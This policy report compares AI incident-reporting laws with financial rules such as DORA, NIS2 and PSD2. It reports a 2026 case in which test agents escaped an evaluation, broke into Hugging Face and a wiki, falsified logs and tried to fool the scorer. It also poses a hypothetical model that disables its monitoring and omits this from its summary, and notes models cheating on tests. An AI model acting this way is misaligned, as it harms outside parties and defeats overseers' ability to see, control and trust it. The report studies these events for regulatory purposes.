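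New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically to California, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Developers will have only one definition to learn, but any gap in it will exist in all three states.

### Whether the EU cases were reportable

OpenAI may have had no duty to report the Hugging Face intrusion to the AI Office. The AI Act might not apply to a model in testing, and even if it does, the intrusion might not have caused any of the listed harms.

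The scope is in doubt because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters, an analyst at the think tank cep, concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably falls outside the reporting duty for this reason. The evaluation was internal, the model was unreleased, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. Küsters considers the gap structural, because developers run their most demanding capability tests before release. Aviation does better, since its independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as certified planes.

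The Commission reads the law more broadly. It told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including the kind of testing that OpenAI and Anthropic did, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would decide case by case. Recital 97 of the Act gives this reading some support, because it exempts purely internal use only where that use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. Article 2(8) also does not exempt testing "in real world conditions". The drafters were presumably thinking of a company that tries out a product on members of the public, but an agent that leaves its test environment and enters someone else's servers is also operating in real-world conditions.

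Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach does not give developers enough legal certainty. He added that the Act would need updating if the exemption does cover such escapes. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, argued that nobody can read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for experimental agents that escape. Uuk's argument is a good reason to want the Act to cover these agents, but it is not quite evidence that the text does.

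The exemption may also apply differently to the two models OpenAI was testing. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports OpenAI's statement that an internal model it never released was mainly responsible for the intrusion. Arnold and Llerena also describe that model as unreleased, but they don't describe the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, that way. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market, OpenAI had reporting duties for it whatever the status of the internal model. Someone would then have to work out how much each model contributed, which would be difficult because hundreds of agents shared their findings on a message board.

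The doubt about harm is harder to remove. The agents took credentials and private code, but nobody died and no power station stopped. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably would not cover the intrusion. Stolen code and days of emergency work could be called serious harm to property, but that stretches the phrase. The Commission has said in guidelines that cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents, but these are not binding. OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, which sets a reporting deadline specifically for cybersecurity breaches.

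Herbosch and Hannes Bastians, writing in the legal publication Lawfare in October 2026, concluded that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. This seems the better reading for a company that has signed the Code, and OpenAI did report. A company that has not signed would have a reasonable argument for not reporting. A mandatory duty would then depend partly on a voluntary commitment, which is awkward. By mid-October the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) noted that the investigation raised the same question of scope.

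The German wiki is an even weaker fit, because anyone could edit the site, the agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown measurable harm. OpenAI nevertheless reported this case too. According to The Next Web, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed to Reuters that a report had arrived. He would not say when OpenAI sent it, and it is unclear which obligation OpenAI thought it was fulfilling. A developer may report more than it has to, and OpenAI had a reason to do so because the Commission can now fine it.

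OpenAI filed no formal report about RubyGems, and Euractiv notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an event must be to require one. OpenAI says its agents only fetched public information, which would not be a serious incident on any reading of the law. The researchers say the agents tried to exploit a flaw, but a failed attempt would have no harmful outcome to report.

### Why California received no report

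Arnold and Llerena, who work on AI law at the research group LawAI, compared the intrusion with California's list in July, shortly after OpenAI's first disclosure. The intrusion had injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so they set aside every kind of incident except deception. OpenAI would have had to report deception only if three conditions were all met.

They found that the condition about deceptive techniques was arguably met. The agents had bypassed restrictions and looked for material that would help them pass the test. But the agents may simply have used every means available, and the public did not yet know whether they had tried to hide this. The condition about evaluations was also arguably met, because the test was designed to measure hacking ability in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The condition that the event demonstrate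 materially increased catastrophic risk was the least likely to be met. They reasoned that autonomous hacking makes a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in capability, and that a break-in with limited financial damage is far less serious than mass injury.

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had falsified records and tried to fool the scorer, which strengthens the case for deception. An agent that edits its own log is harder to see as merely resourceful, which was a possible reading in July. The findings came out more than two weeks after Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services had told legislators that the hack did not meet the threshold.

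But whether the intrusion had to be reported would probably still have depended on the condition about catastrophic risk. Models that had evaded their developer's control carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The statute names both the evasion and the unsupervised attack as routes to catastrophe, so the intrusion lacked only the scale of one. Because the statute does not specify a baseline for measuring an increase in risk, one official could reasonably conclude that the event showed such a catastrophe to be more likely than anyone had thought, and another that a theft of code shows little about the deaths of 50 people.

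SB 53 mentions evaluations only in its deception limb, where it excludes only those designed to elicit the deception. Mission Local repeats a common account that is too narrow when it describes the law's reporting requirements as limited to incidents outside an evaluation. DORA makes a similar exception by limiting incidents to events the firm did not plan. A bank that hires people to attack its systems does not have to report that they succeeded, but if they crash the payment system by mistake, the crash is an incident. On the same principle, a model's unplanned escape should not be excluded because it happened during a planned hacking test.

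California does have a reason for its position. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law does not aim to collect reports of every cybersecurity incident at AI companies. An emergency office has little use for a notice of every stolen password. But in 2026 the state's definition excluded much more than that, including the cases at Anthropic and Meta and the German wiki. Fischer and Presta add an OpenAI agent's breach of the statistics portal of Australia's public health insurance scheme (Medicare) and intrusions by Google's Gemini into three companies during an outside laboratory's test. They conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the bar. The New York and Illinois laws would not have changed this if they had been in force.

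Arnold and Llerena object that the law requires a developer to know whether an event involved deception or showed increased risk before deciding whether to report it, when often the developer cannot tell until someone has investigated. The government would learn of a catastrophe anyway, so requiring a report only after one gives it little new information. They would make theft of a model and loss of control reportable even without harm. They would also include events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capability in fields such as biology or hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. They think developers could manage such a wide definition because the state laws require only a short report.

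### Earlier and proposed definitions

American legislators had already written a wider definition and then abandoned it. The bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, recorded in AGORA's database of AI legislation as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, defined an "artificial intelligence safety incident" as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". This could happen through, for example, a model behaving autonomously in a way no user had requested, the escape or theft of its weights, or a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. An earlier text of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, had nearly the same list and required "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm. New York dropped this definition when it adopted California's.

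Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. It probably would have, because the agents acted without a request and the controls on their internet access had clearly failed. OpenAI could still have disputed whether the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, much as it could dispute catastrophic risk under SB 53. But SB 1047 had the advantage of not also requiring the model to have deceived its developer.

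On 21 August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Next Web reports that the company wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI's definition of such incidents would include conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The company also wants stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

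The proposed change in coverage may be smaller than it sounds. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk already mentions a model's development and internal use, and the official reporting form must ask whether the incident was associated with internal use, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. The change in coverage would mainly help with a model that has not yet used enough computing power in training to qualify as a frontier model. The new kind of event matters more. It would cover the Hugging Face intrusion without a debate about catastrophe. It might also cover an unsuccessful attempt like the one alleged at RubyGems, because the conduct only has to be capable of compromising information.

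OpenAI's proposed definition would still exclude the German wiki case, because a site that anyone can edit has no relevant security controls to get past and holds little confidential information. It would also exclude any misbehaviour that stays within the developer's own network. OpenAI understandably proposed a definition that fits the incident it had already disclosed, but the next incident may look different.

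California had not adopted the change as of 30 November 2026, when Fischer and Presta described its definition as still narrow. The law provides a slower route to revision by directing the California Department of Technology to recommend updates every year (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), though the legislature would have to enact them. According to the Carnegie study that Ziosi worked on, one of California's remaining tasks is to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

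### Near misses and dangerous test results

The financial rules are less helpful for events that cause no damage. DORA lets firms voluntarily notify their supervisor of a "significant cyber threat", meaning one whose technical characteristics indicate it could lead to a major incident. NIS2 allows voluntary notice of both threats and near misses. A threat may be just a newly discovered way to attack common software, whereas in a near miss something has begun to go wrong. The US rule has no category for either. But DORA does require firms to *record* significant threats and all ICT-related incidents, including minor ones, so a suspicious supervisor can ask for the records later.

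AI laws either leave the reporting of near misses voluntary or don't address it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) surveys the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own. It cites an earlier comparison of SB 53 and the EU AI Act, which found that neither law requires reporting of near misses, and it finds the same gap in the jurisdictions surveyed. Both laws also lack a way to combine related incidents that are individually too small to report, whereas DORA's phrase "a series of linked events" allows this. The prohibitions in the survey concern what someone does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so authorities must usually wait for harm before enforcing them.

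The argument for making near-miss reports compulsory is that the worst harms are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents escape their test environments 50 times a year and that each escape has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. A law that requires reports only of catastrophes would then produce one report about every twenty years. After five years, there would be a 78% chance that the authority had received none. It would also expect no reports if the escapes were completely harmless, so it could hardly tell the two situations apart. If the law also covered the escapes themselves, the authority would have 250 cases to study. Banks have outages often enough that a supervisor can learn from the damage, but AI catastrophes will hopefully be too rare for that, so most of the evidence about them will have to come from near misses.

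One practical objection is that real precursors are harder to count than the 50 escapes in the example, because they are numerous and it isn't always clear what qualifies. The UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions against real systems and people in only ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. Arnold and Llerena note that METR found models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. If every attempt is a near miss, a developer running tens of thousands of agents might have to send the authority thousands of reports, most of them about an agent that faked a test result. If only attempts that "could have" led to disaster count, someone has to judge what could have happened, and two engineers may disagree.

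Near-miss reports can also be dangerous. A useful account of how a model defeated its monitoring would also help someone defeat the same monitoring elsewhere. SB 53 addresses this risk for the reports it does require by exempting them from California's public records law and requiring the state to strongly consider cybersecurity and national security before passing them on. Even so, a larger collection of reports would be a more attractive target for theft. Developers might also test less if they had to report every alarming result, so Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for risk assessments alongside any duty to report the results.

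*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a way to reduce the vagueness. Before releasing a frontier model to the public, its developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose national security risks. Test results would support narrow claims, which would support broader ones. An incident would be any event that weakens a claim in the document. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot meaningfully help a technical person without cybersecurity expertise to attack critical infrastructure. If the developer later found that the model had guided such a person through an attack on an electricity substation, it would have to report this even if the attack did not cut off power.

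The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering the incident. The agency could coordinate an emergency response, investigate the cause with extensive access to the model, and require all relevant developers to improve their safeguards. Ortega models each of these steps on other dangerous industries. In 2024 an American nuclear operator notified its regulator because a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown. Genetic engineering laboratories also report when an organism escapes containment, even if nobody came close to falling ill.

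Ortega prefers this to the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" death, disrupted infrastructure and other harms. A developer's on-call staff may not know enough about water treatment, for example, to judge whether an attack on a plant could plausibly become a disaster. With a national security case, they would do much of the thinking in advance and then check the event against a list of claims.

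However, a developer would have an incentive to claim as little as possible. Ortega acknowledges this and suggests that the agency review each case and insist on broad claims, for example that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But the broader the claim, the more judgement it takes to decide whether an event weakens it, and Ortega does not say how strong the evidence must be. The proposal also applies only to publicly released models, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face evaluation, though Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use.

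The comparison with nuclear power is also weaker than it looks. Ortega bases it mainly on the worst outcomes being similar in scale, with thousands of deaths in a short time. Nuclear engineers can explain how a failed containment building contributes to a release of radiation, but nobody can yet explain with the same confidence how agents that leave notes for each other contribute to a catastrophe. This uncertainty makes it harder to choose which precursors must be reported, but it is also a reason to collect reports of them.

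### A model that switches off its monitoring

A hypothetical case shows how much these definitions differ. A developer gives an unreleased frontier model a routine programming task on its internal network. The model finds the program that records its actions, switches it off for forty minutes, finishes the task and switches the program back on. It leaves this out of its summary of the work. An engineer notices the gap in the log the next morning. The model did not touch anything outside the company, but nobody knows what it did in those forty minutes apart from finishing the task.

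The answers for the three financial rules assume that the developer is a firm they cover.

| Definition | Is the event reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Probably not | An unplanned loss of data makes it an incident for the firm's records, but no critical service suffered |
| NIS2 | Probably not | An incident, but significant only if it could cause severe disruption or considerable damage |
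| US bank notification rule | No | Actual harm to a system, but no likely disruption of the firm's operations |
| EU AI Act | No | None of the four harmful outcomes, and the testing exemption may apply |
| SB 53, New York and Illinois | Arguable | Deception of the developer, if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Arguable, more likely yes | Controls failed, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm |
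| OpenAI's proposed amendment | No | No third party |
| OECD serious hazard | Arguable | Depends on whether harm could plausibly follow |
| Ortega's proposal | Yes, if it covered internal models | Weakens any claim that monitoring would catch misbehaviour |

Most people would probably want someone outside the company to know about this event. It is good evidence that the developer's monitoring is inadequate, and if the developer uses the same monitoring on other models, their clean records are less reliable too. Yet no law in the table clearly requires a report, though California's deception limb comes closest. That limb is better suited to AI than anything in the financial rules, under which the event would count only as a gap in a log.

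If the developer had set up the test to see whether the model would disable its monitoring, the result would be a finding rather than an incident, and SB 53 would exclude it from incident reporting. This is reasonable, because a firm that looks for faults should not have to treat each one it finds as an emergency. But the finding would be as informative as an incident. DORA has a separate channel for such findings, which requires large financial firms to commission realistic attacks on their own systems and give the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing them. California has the beginnings of a similar channel, since large developers can confidentially submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

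The financial rules suggest a different way to define unplanned incidents. They list a few properties that a computer system must have and treat the loss of any one as an incident, so nobody has to foresee what harm might follow. For a frontier model, the corresponding properties might be that it stays in the environment where its developer put it, that the developer can see what it does and can stop it, and that its weights stay secret. An unplanned loss of any of these would be an incident. The hypothetical event and the Hugging Face escape would both qualify immediately. In the RubyGems case, the main question would be whether the agents had permission to use the registry as they did, rather than whether they meant any harm. OpenAI's records may show whether they had permission.

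Such a definition would need to be paired with a minimum set of required controls. Otherwise, a developer that never monitored its models would have less to report than a careful competitor, because it could not lose the ability to see what they do. DORA avoids this problem by also requiring firms to have controls, while SB 53 largely leaves developers to design their own. With required controls, lawmakers could describe most of the 2026 events in advance, so the first premise of the argument for copying finance holds if they copy the form of the definition and change what it protects. The definition would still cover a very large number of events, because it would include monitoring lapses of a few seconds that nobody needs to know about.

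## How severe an incident must be

Once a law has defined the kind of event that firms may have to report, it needs a severity threshold so that the authority hears about serious cases but not about a few seconds of lost monitoring. A firm must be able to apply the threshold soon after the event, because an early warning is of little use if the firm takes three weeks to decide whether to send it. DORA's threshold relies mostly on counts, which suits banks better than AI developers.

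### DORA's test step by step

DORA names the criteria for a major incident, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) supplies the figures. A firm first checks whether the incident affected a critical service. It did if at least one of these is true:

- The incident affected ICT that supports one of the firm's critical or important functions.
- It affected a financial service that needs authorisation or registration, or that authorities supervise.
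- Someone gained malicious, unauthorised access to the firm's systems.

An incident can be major only if it affected a critical service, no matter how long it lasted or what it cost. Such an incident can become major in two ways. One is malicious, unauthorised access that may result in data losses. This access counts as affecting a critical service, so it makes an incident major by itself, even if the firm doesn't yet know what the intruder took. The European Commission singled out intrusions because they may meet few of the other criteria at first but have serious consequences later.

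The other way is to reach the thresholds for at least two of six criteria. Meeting any one of the conditions listed beside a criterion is enough to reach its threshold.

| Criterion | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Clients, counterparts and transactions | More than 10% of the clients using the service; more than 100,000 clients; more than 30% of the financial counterparts involved in the service; more than 10% of the daily average number of transactions; more than 10% of their daily average value; any client or counterpart important to the firm's business objectives or to the market |
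| Reputation | Media coverage; repeated complaints from different clients or counterparts; actual or likely failure to meet regulatory requirements; actual or likely loss of clients with a material effect on the business |
| Duration and downtime | Incident longer than 24 hours; downtime longer than 2 hours for ICT services that support critical or important functions |
| Geographical spread | Impact in two or more EU member states |
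| Data losses | Damage to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements |
| Cost | Actual or likely costs and losses above €100,000 |

The percentages let the same test work for small and large firms. The fixed figure of 100,000 clients is mainly for large firms, because 9% of a very large bank's clients can be a great many people. The cost figure includes staff overtime, legal advice, compensation to customers and lost revenue, without subtracting anything the firm later recovers. It leaves out insurance premiums and improvements made after the incident. A firm must estimate any number it doesn't know.

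Incidents that are not major individually also count together as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and collectively meet the test above. All firms except microenterprises and some other small firms must check for such patterns every month. The European Commission reasoned that repeated failures with one cause can point to weaknesses in how a firm manages risk.

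Firms can also use the criteria to assess a threat that has not yet caused an incident. A cyber threat is "significant", and a firm may report it voluntarily, if it is very likely to materialise, could affect critical functions or other parties, and could meet one of the main criteria if it did materialise, such as the one for clients and transactions.

### A worked example

In an invented example, 1.2 million clients of a Belgian bank make payments through its app, for a total of 400,000 payments on an average day. At 9:00 one Tuesday, a faulty server stops payments for 90,000 of these clients, many of them small businesses. The bank restores the service at 12:30, after 52,000 payments have failed.

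| Step | The bank's figure | Threshold | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical service | Payments, which require authorisation | Any critical service | Yes |
| Malicious access | None | Any that may lose data | No |
| Clients | 90,000, or 7.5% | More than 100,000, or 10% | No |
| Number of transactions | 52,000, or 13% of the daily average | More than 10% | Yes |
| Reputation | No press, a few complaints about different things | Press coverage or repeated complaints | No |
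| Downtime | 3.5 hours | More than 2 hours | Yes |
| Member states | Belgium only | Two or more | No |
| Data losses | None | Harm to business objectives or compliance | No |
| Cost | About €60,000 | More than €100,000 | No |

The failed payments meet the single criterion that covers clients and transactions, even though too few clients lost the service to meet it on their own. The downtime meets a second criterion, so the incident is major.

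If the bank had repaired the server by 10:50, the downtime would have been 1 hour 50 minutes, and the incident would not have been major even if just as many payments had failed. Coverage of this shorter outage in a local newspaper would have made it major. If instead the same fault had caused another outage of the same length two months later, the bank would presumably have combined the two and reported one major incident with 3 hours 40 minutes of downtime.

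These results are a little arbitrary, as with any fixed threshold, but the bank's staff can fill in nearly every line of the table by the afternoon. They can only guess the cost on the first day, which doesn't matter here because the incident has to meet only two criteria and already does. Using several criteria lets the test work even when some information is missing.

### NIS2 and the US rule

Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it has caused, or is capable of causing, severe operational disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others. For cloud providers, search engines and several other kinds of digital business, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) turned this wording into specific criteria. Any one of them is enough. Those common to all these businesses are:

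- a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of annual turnover, whichever is lower
- the theft of the organisation's trade secrets
- a person's death, or considerable damage to someone's health
- successful and suspectedly malicious access to its systems that could severely disrupt its operations

For financial losses, trade secrets, death and injury, an incident counts if it could cause the harm, even if it hasn't. Interruptions also have thresholds, which depend on the type of provider. In the table, "5% or 1 million" means more than 5% of the service's users in the EU or more than 1 million of them, whichever is smaller.

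| Provider | Complete outage | Slow or partial service |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name services, which find the network address for a website's name | More than 30 minutes | Average response over 10 seconds for more than an hour |
| Registries of top-level domains such as .eu | Any length | Average response over 10 seconds for more than an hour |
| Cloud, content delivery and managed services | More than 30 minutes | 5% or 1 million, for more than an hour |
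| Data centres | Any length | More than an hour |
| Online marketplaces, search engines and social networks | 5% or 1 million, any length | 5% or 1 million, any length |

Planned maintenance doesn't count. The period for recurring incidents is again six months, but NIS2 adds up only their financial costs. A series of incidents with a low total cost therefore doesn't become significant this way.

The words "capable of causing" make NIS2 more demanding than DORA in one way, since an organisation has to report harm that may never happen. The European Commission gives the example of an attacker who stays in a company's systems in order to disrupt its services later. The wording is weak because almost any intrusion is capable of causing harm. Organisations could report a great deal or very little, depending on how strictly they apply it. Hospitals and energy companies have to apply the general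 wording because the implementing regulation does not cover them.

Under the trade secrets criterion, a cloud provider that developed a frontier model might have to report an incident that could expose the model's weights, even if nobody was hurt, because the weights are presumably among the provider's most valuable secrets. California's law, by contrast, requires a report of stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury.

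The US bank notification rule sets no numerical thresholds. A notification incident is one that has materially disrupted or degraded any of the following, or is reasonably likely to do so: the bank's ability to serve a material portion of its customers; a business line whose failure would cost the bank a material amount of revenue, profit or franchise value; or operations whose failure would threaten the financial stability of the United States. The closest the agencies come to a threshold is an example in their preamble of an attack that keeps customers out of their accounts for more than four hours. The agencies expected about 150 notices a year.

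A qualitative test of this kind suits an industry where nobody yet knows which numbers matter. In banking, it works partly because banks and supervisors broadly agree on what material disruption of a bank looks like, and can phone each other when they disagree. AI developers and their authorities have less shared experience. SB 53 also uses a qualitative test for deception, "materially increased catastrophic risk", which California's officials and outside lawyers found hard to apply to the Hugging Face intrusion.

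### What DORA's thresholds caught in 2025

The best evidence on how the thresholds work is the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026). Financial firms reported 3,383 major incidents from DORA's first year, or 0.18 for each firm that DORA covers. Banks reported more than 2,000 of these, over 60% of the total, and payment firms reported another 16%. The number from banks is many times what the American agencies expected from their own rule, although the American figure is only an estimate.

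The supervisors counted only incidents for which the firm had sent a final report by 5 February 2026. About 15% of the major incidents notified in 2025 had no final report by then, which implies that firms notified about 4,000 in all. Leaving out incidents without a final report avoids counting any that the firm may later downgrade. But the incidents that take longest to investigate are the most likely to be missing, so the missing ones may be worse than average.

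Each affected firm also reports separately, so one event can appear in the total many times. On 27 February 2025, a faulty storage component stopped T2, the system euro area banks use to make large payments to each other, for about ten hours. On 28 April, a blackout cut off power in Spain and Portugal. Both caused peaks in the monthly figures. One firm that supplies market data or similar services inflated its sector's total by applying the criteria differently from everyone else for much of the year.

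Most incidents qualified as major because of their duration or downtime, or because of the clients, counterparts and transactions they affected. About 16% met the reputation criterion. About a third affected more than one country, and roughly 8% of all incidents affected more than ten.

Firms could choose more than one type and cause for the same incident, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

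- System failures accounted for 51% of incidents by type, external events for 27%, payment-related incidents for 18% and cybersecurity incidents for 10%.
- The root cause was a system failure or malfunction in half of all incidents, an external event in 32%, a process failure in 19% and human error in 12%.
- A failure at a third party, such as a software supplier or another financial firm, lay behind 29%.

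Among the cybersecurity incidents, a third involved attacks that flood a service with traffic, and 31% involved stealing or manipulating data.

Most incidents had small effects. Almost 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any, though a few affected more than a million. About 32% affected no transactions, and another 26% affected fewer than 1,000. The supervisors describe this combined share as two thirds, but the two figures add up to 58%. Only 30 incidents, about 1%, affected more than a million transactions. Fewer than 18% of incidents affected other financial firms that did business with the reporting firm.

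Firms reported a cost of zero for almost 40% of the incidents and a cost below €1,000 for about 10%. For another 15%, they left the field empty. The zeros are hard to believe, because staff time spent handling an incident counts as a cost, and the European Supervisory Authorities suspect that firms filled in the form incorrectly. Some firms entered dates in the field for money recovered. The supervisors did not yet have a full set of automatic checks for such errors, and about 7% of submissions did not reach the database. They also suspect that banks failed to label some payment-related incidents as such.

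The European Supervisory Authorities suggest that the effects were small because firms detected incidents early and contained them. The thresholds could also explain this, because they count some incidents with small effects as major. For example, if 40 of a small investment firm's 300 clients cannot log in for three hours, the incident is major because it affects more than 10% of clients and the downtime exceeds two hours. Telling the two explanations apart would require comparing these incidents with the minor ones, which firms record but don't have to report.

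Data on reported incidents also cannot show what the thresholds miss. The supervisors think the low share of cybersecurity incidents may be a sign that firms' defences work, but the share would also be low if firms were failing to notice intruders, or noticing them and classifying the intrusions as minor. DORA's special route for malicious access should reduce this misclassification, but it cannot help firms notice intruders.

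The thresholds seem to catch the large disruptions, along with many small ones. This tradeoff is reasonable if reports take little effort to write and the recipient can sort them, since 30 very large incidents among 3,383 are not hard to find when sorted by number of transactions. The tradeoff would be worse for an AI authority with only a few staff and no comparable measure to sort by.

### Revising the payment thresholds from data

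EU supervisors had needed to correct reporting thresholds once before. Banks and payment firms had been reporting major payment incidents since January 2018 under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), using guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), one of the three EU supervisory authorities. The guidelines set two levels of impact, and an incident was major if it met one criterion at the higher level or three at the lower.

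By the end of 2019 the authorities had received 5,763 reports. The EBA's *Consultation Paper on the revision of the Guidelines on major incident reporting* (2020) used them to check the thresholds and found these too low for some operational incidents and too high for some security incidents. About 95% of the reports concerned operational failures, many with very little impact, such as temporary glitches or a problem with a single process. Only 5% concerned security, and some security incidents that supervisors considered important did not reach the thresholds.

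The EBA proposed to raise the higher-level threshold for the value of affected transactions from €5 million to €15 million. It calculated that this would remove 30% of the reports sent because of that criterion alone. It proposed to raise the lower-level threshold from €100,000 to €500,000, and to ignore the lower-level criteria for transactions and users when a firm had been unable to process payments for an hour or less. It also proposed a new criterion for breaches of security measures. It kept the method of combining criteria because the reports suggested that it worked. About 25% of incidents had qualified through a single higher-level criterion, 8% through lower-level criteria alone and 67% through a mixture.

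In its *Response to consultation paper on the draft revised Guidelines*, the European Banking Federation supported the increase but suggested a higher figure, such as €25 million, because a large bank could reach €15 million during a short interruption. Another *Response to consultation paper on the draft revised Guidelines* describes a problem with measuring downtime. If a bank's last batch of payments for the day fails, the payments may wait until the next morning even if the bank repairs the fault in five minutes, so the "downtime" is 12 hours. DORA's rules now use the longer figure, counting downtime until the firm has delivered the delayed service.

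In June 2021 the EBA (2021) adopted revised *Guidelines on major incidents reporting under PSD2*, which it expected to reduce the number of reportable incidents by more than 10%. After the consultation it narrowed the new security criterion to malicious actions that had compromised systems used for payments. The revised guidelines applied from January 2022 until DORA replaced them on 17 January 2025. The Commission drew on them for DORA's criteria.

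PSD2 is good evidence that an authority can start with imperfect thresholds and improve them. But the revision took four years and drew on thousands of reports. The EBA could tell from the reports which thresholds were too low, but it had to rely on supervisors' experience to learn which security incidents were missing. An AI law that starts with a very high threshold will therefore be hard to correct, because the authority will have almost no reports to learn from and little experience to fill the gap.

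The same review found that firms had downgraded, or should have downgraded, 27% of the incidents they initially reported as major, even though they could count the clients and payments affected. The EBA considered this normal, because the guidelines also required firms to report incidents that would probably reach the thresholds.

### DORA's criteria and the Hugging Face intrusion

The table shows how Hugging Face and OpenAI would have classified the July intrusion if DORA had applied to them.

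| Criterion | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Critical service | Yes, production systems | Probably not, an internal evaluation |
| Malicious access that may lose data | Yes, if software can be malicious | No, the systems belonged to someone else |
| Clients | Unknown in July | No data or service lost |
| Transactions | No answer | No answer |
| Reputation | Yes, media coverage | Yes, media coverage |
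| Duration over 24 hours | Yes, about two and a half days | Yes, 8 to 13 July |
| Downtime | None known | None known |
| Member states | Unclear | Unclear |
| Data losses | Yes for confidentiality, unclear for business objectives | Not in this intrusion |
| Cost | Not published | Not published |

The result is reasonable for Hugging Face. Its incident would be major because of the malicious access or, failing that, because of its duration and media coverage. The only difficulty is that "malicious" is an odd word for an agent that was trying to pass a test. NIS2's "suspectedly malicious" is easier to apply, because on 16 July Hugging Face did not know whose agents they were and had good reason to suspect malice.

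For OpenAI, the incident fails the first step, because the evaluation was not a service to anyone. Yet the AI laws put the reporting duty on the developer. If the first step were removed, the duration and media coverage would make the incident major for OpenAI too. That would be the right classification, but for poor reasons. The media covered the intrusion because Hugging Face had announced it, so if a developer's models broke in somewhere and no one noticed, the incident would meet one criterion too few. On the German wiki, the agents' activity lasted for weeks, easily meeting the duration criterion, but press coverage began only when Reuters published the story in September.

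The incident would probably have met the cost criterion eventually. DORA counts forensic and advisory work, and METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. If that access counts at list price, the investigation alone would meet the threshold. However, this cost reflects how thoroughly OpenAI investigated, and the same incident would have cost less at a developer that investigated less.

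The intrusion was alarming because models had escaped a closed environment, coordinated with one another and attacked a company unrelated to their task. None of the criteria covers these features. The two criteria that make most incidents major in finance, downtime and the number of clients or transactions affected, are almost useless here.

### Criteria that might suit AI better

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, tried to design criteria for AI by borrowing from older reporting systems, including DORA. Their purpose was to decide which incidents need international coordination, so their threshold is naturally higher than a national authority's would be. An assessor goes through eight criteria in order:

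1. whether AI contributed to the incident
2. whether the field, such as military use, is out of scope
3. whether the incident is of a kind that needs immediate escalation
4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents
5. what kind of harm it did, and how severe the harm was on a five-level scale
6. whether it is spreading across borders
7. whether it is doing irreversible harm in other countries
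8. whether it was a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere

The assessor then escalates the incident, sends an alert or discards it. Gomez and colleagues applied this procedure to ten cases from before the summer of 2026. Five cases led to escalation, two led to an alert and three were discarded.

The paper presents DORA as a middle way between the two main AI laws. The EU AI Act's "serious harm to a person's health" sets no measurable level. California's figures for a catastrophe are clear but so high that a breach with documented psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall far below them. DORA sets several moderate thresholds that a firm can measure. The paper is right about the form of the thresholds, but the Hugging Face case suggests that hardly any of DORA's figures would carry over to AI.

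The most useful of Gomez and colleagues' criteria is immediate escalation, which applies before anyone has confirmed harm. It covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. The World Health Organization set a precedent by requiring countries to report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues think such a trigger makes sense when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single party can see both the dangerous event and its consequences. For example, a developer may see that its model explained how to make a weapon but not what the user did next. DORA's treatment of malicious access follows similar reasoning.

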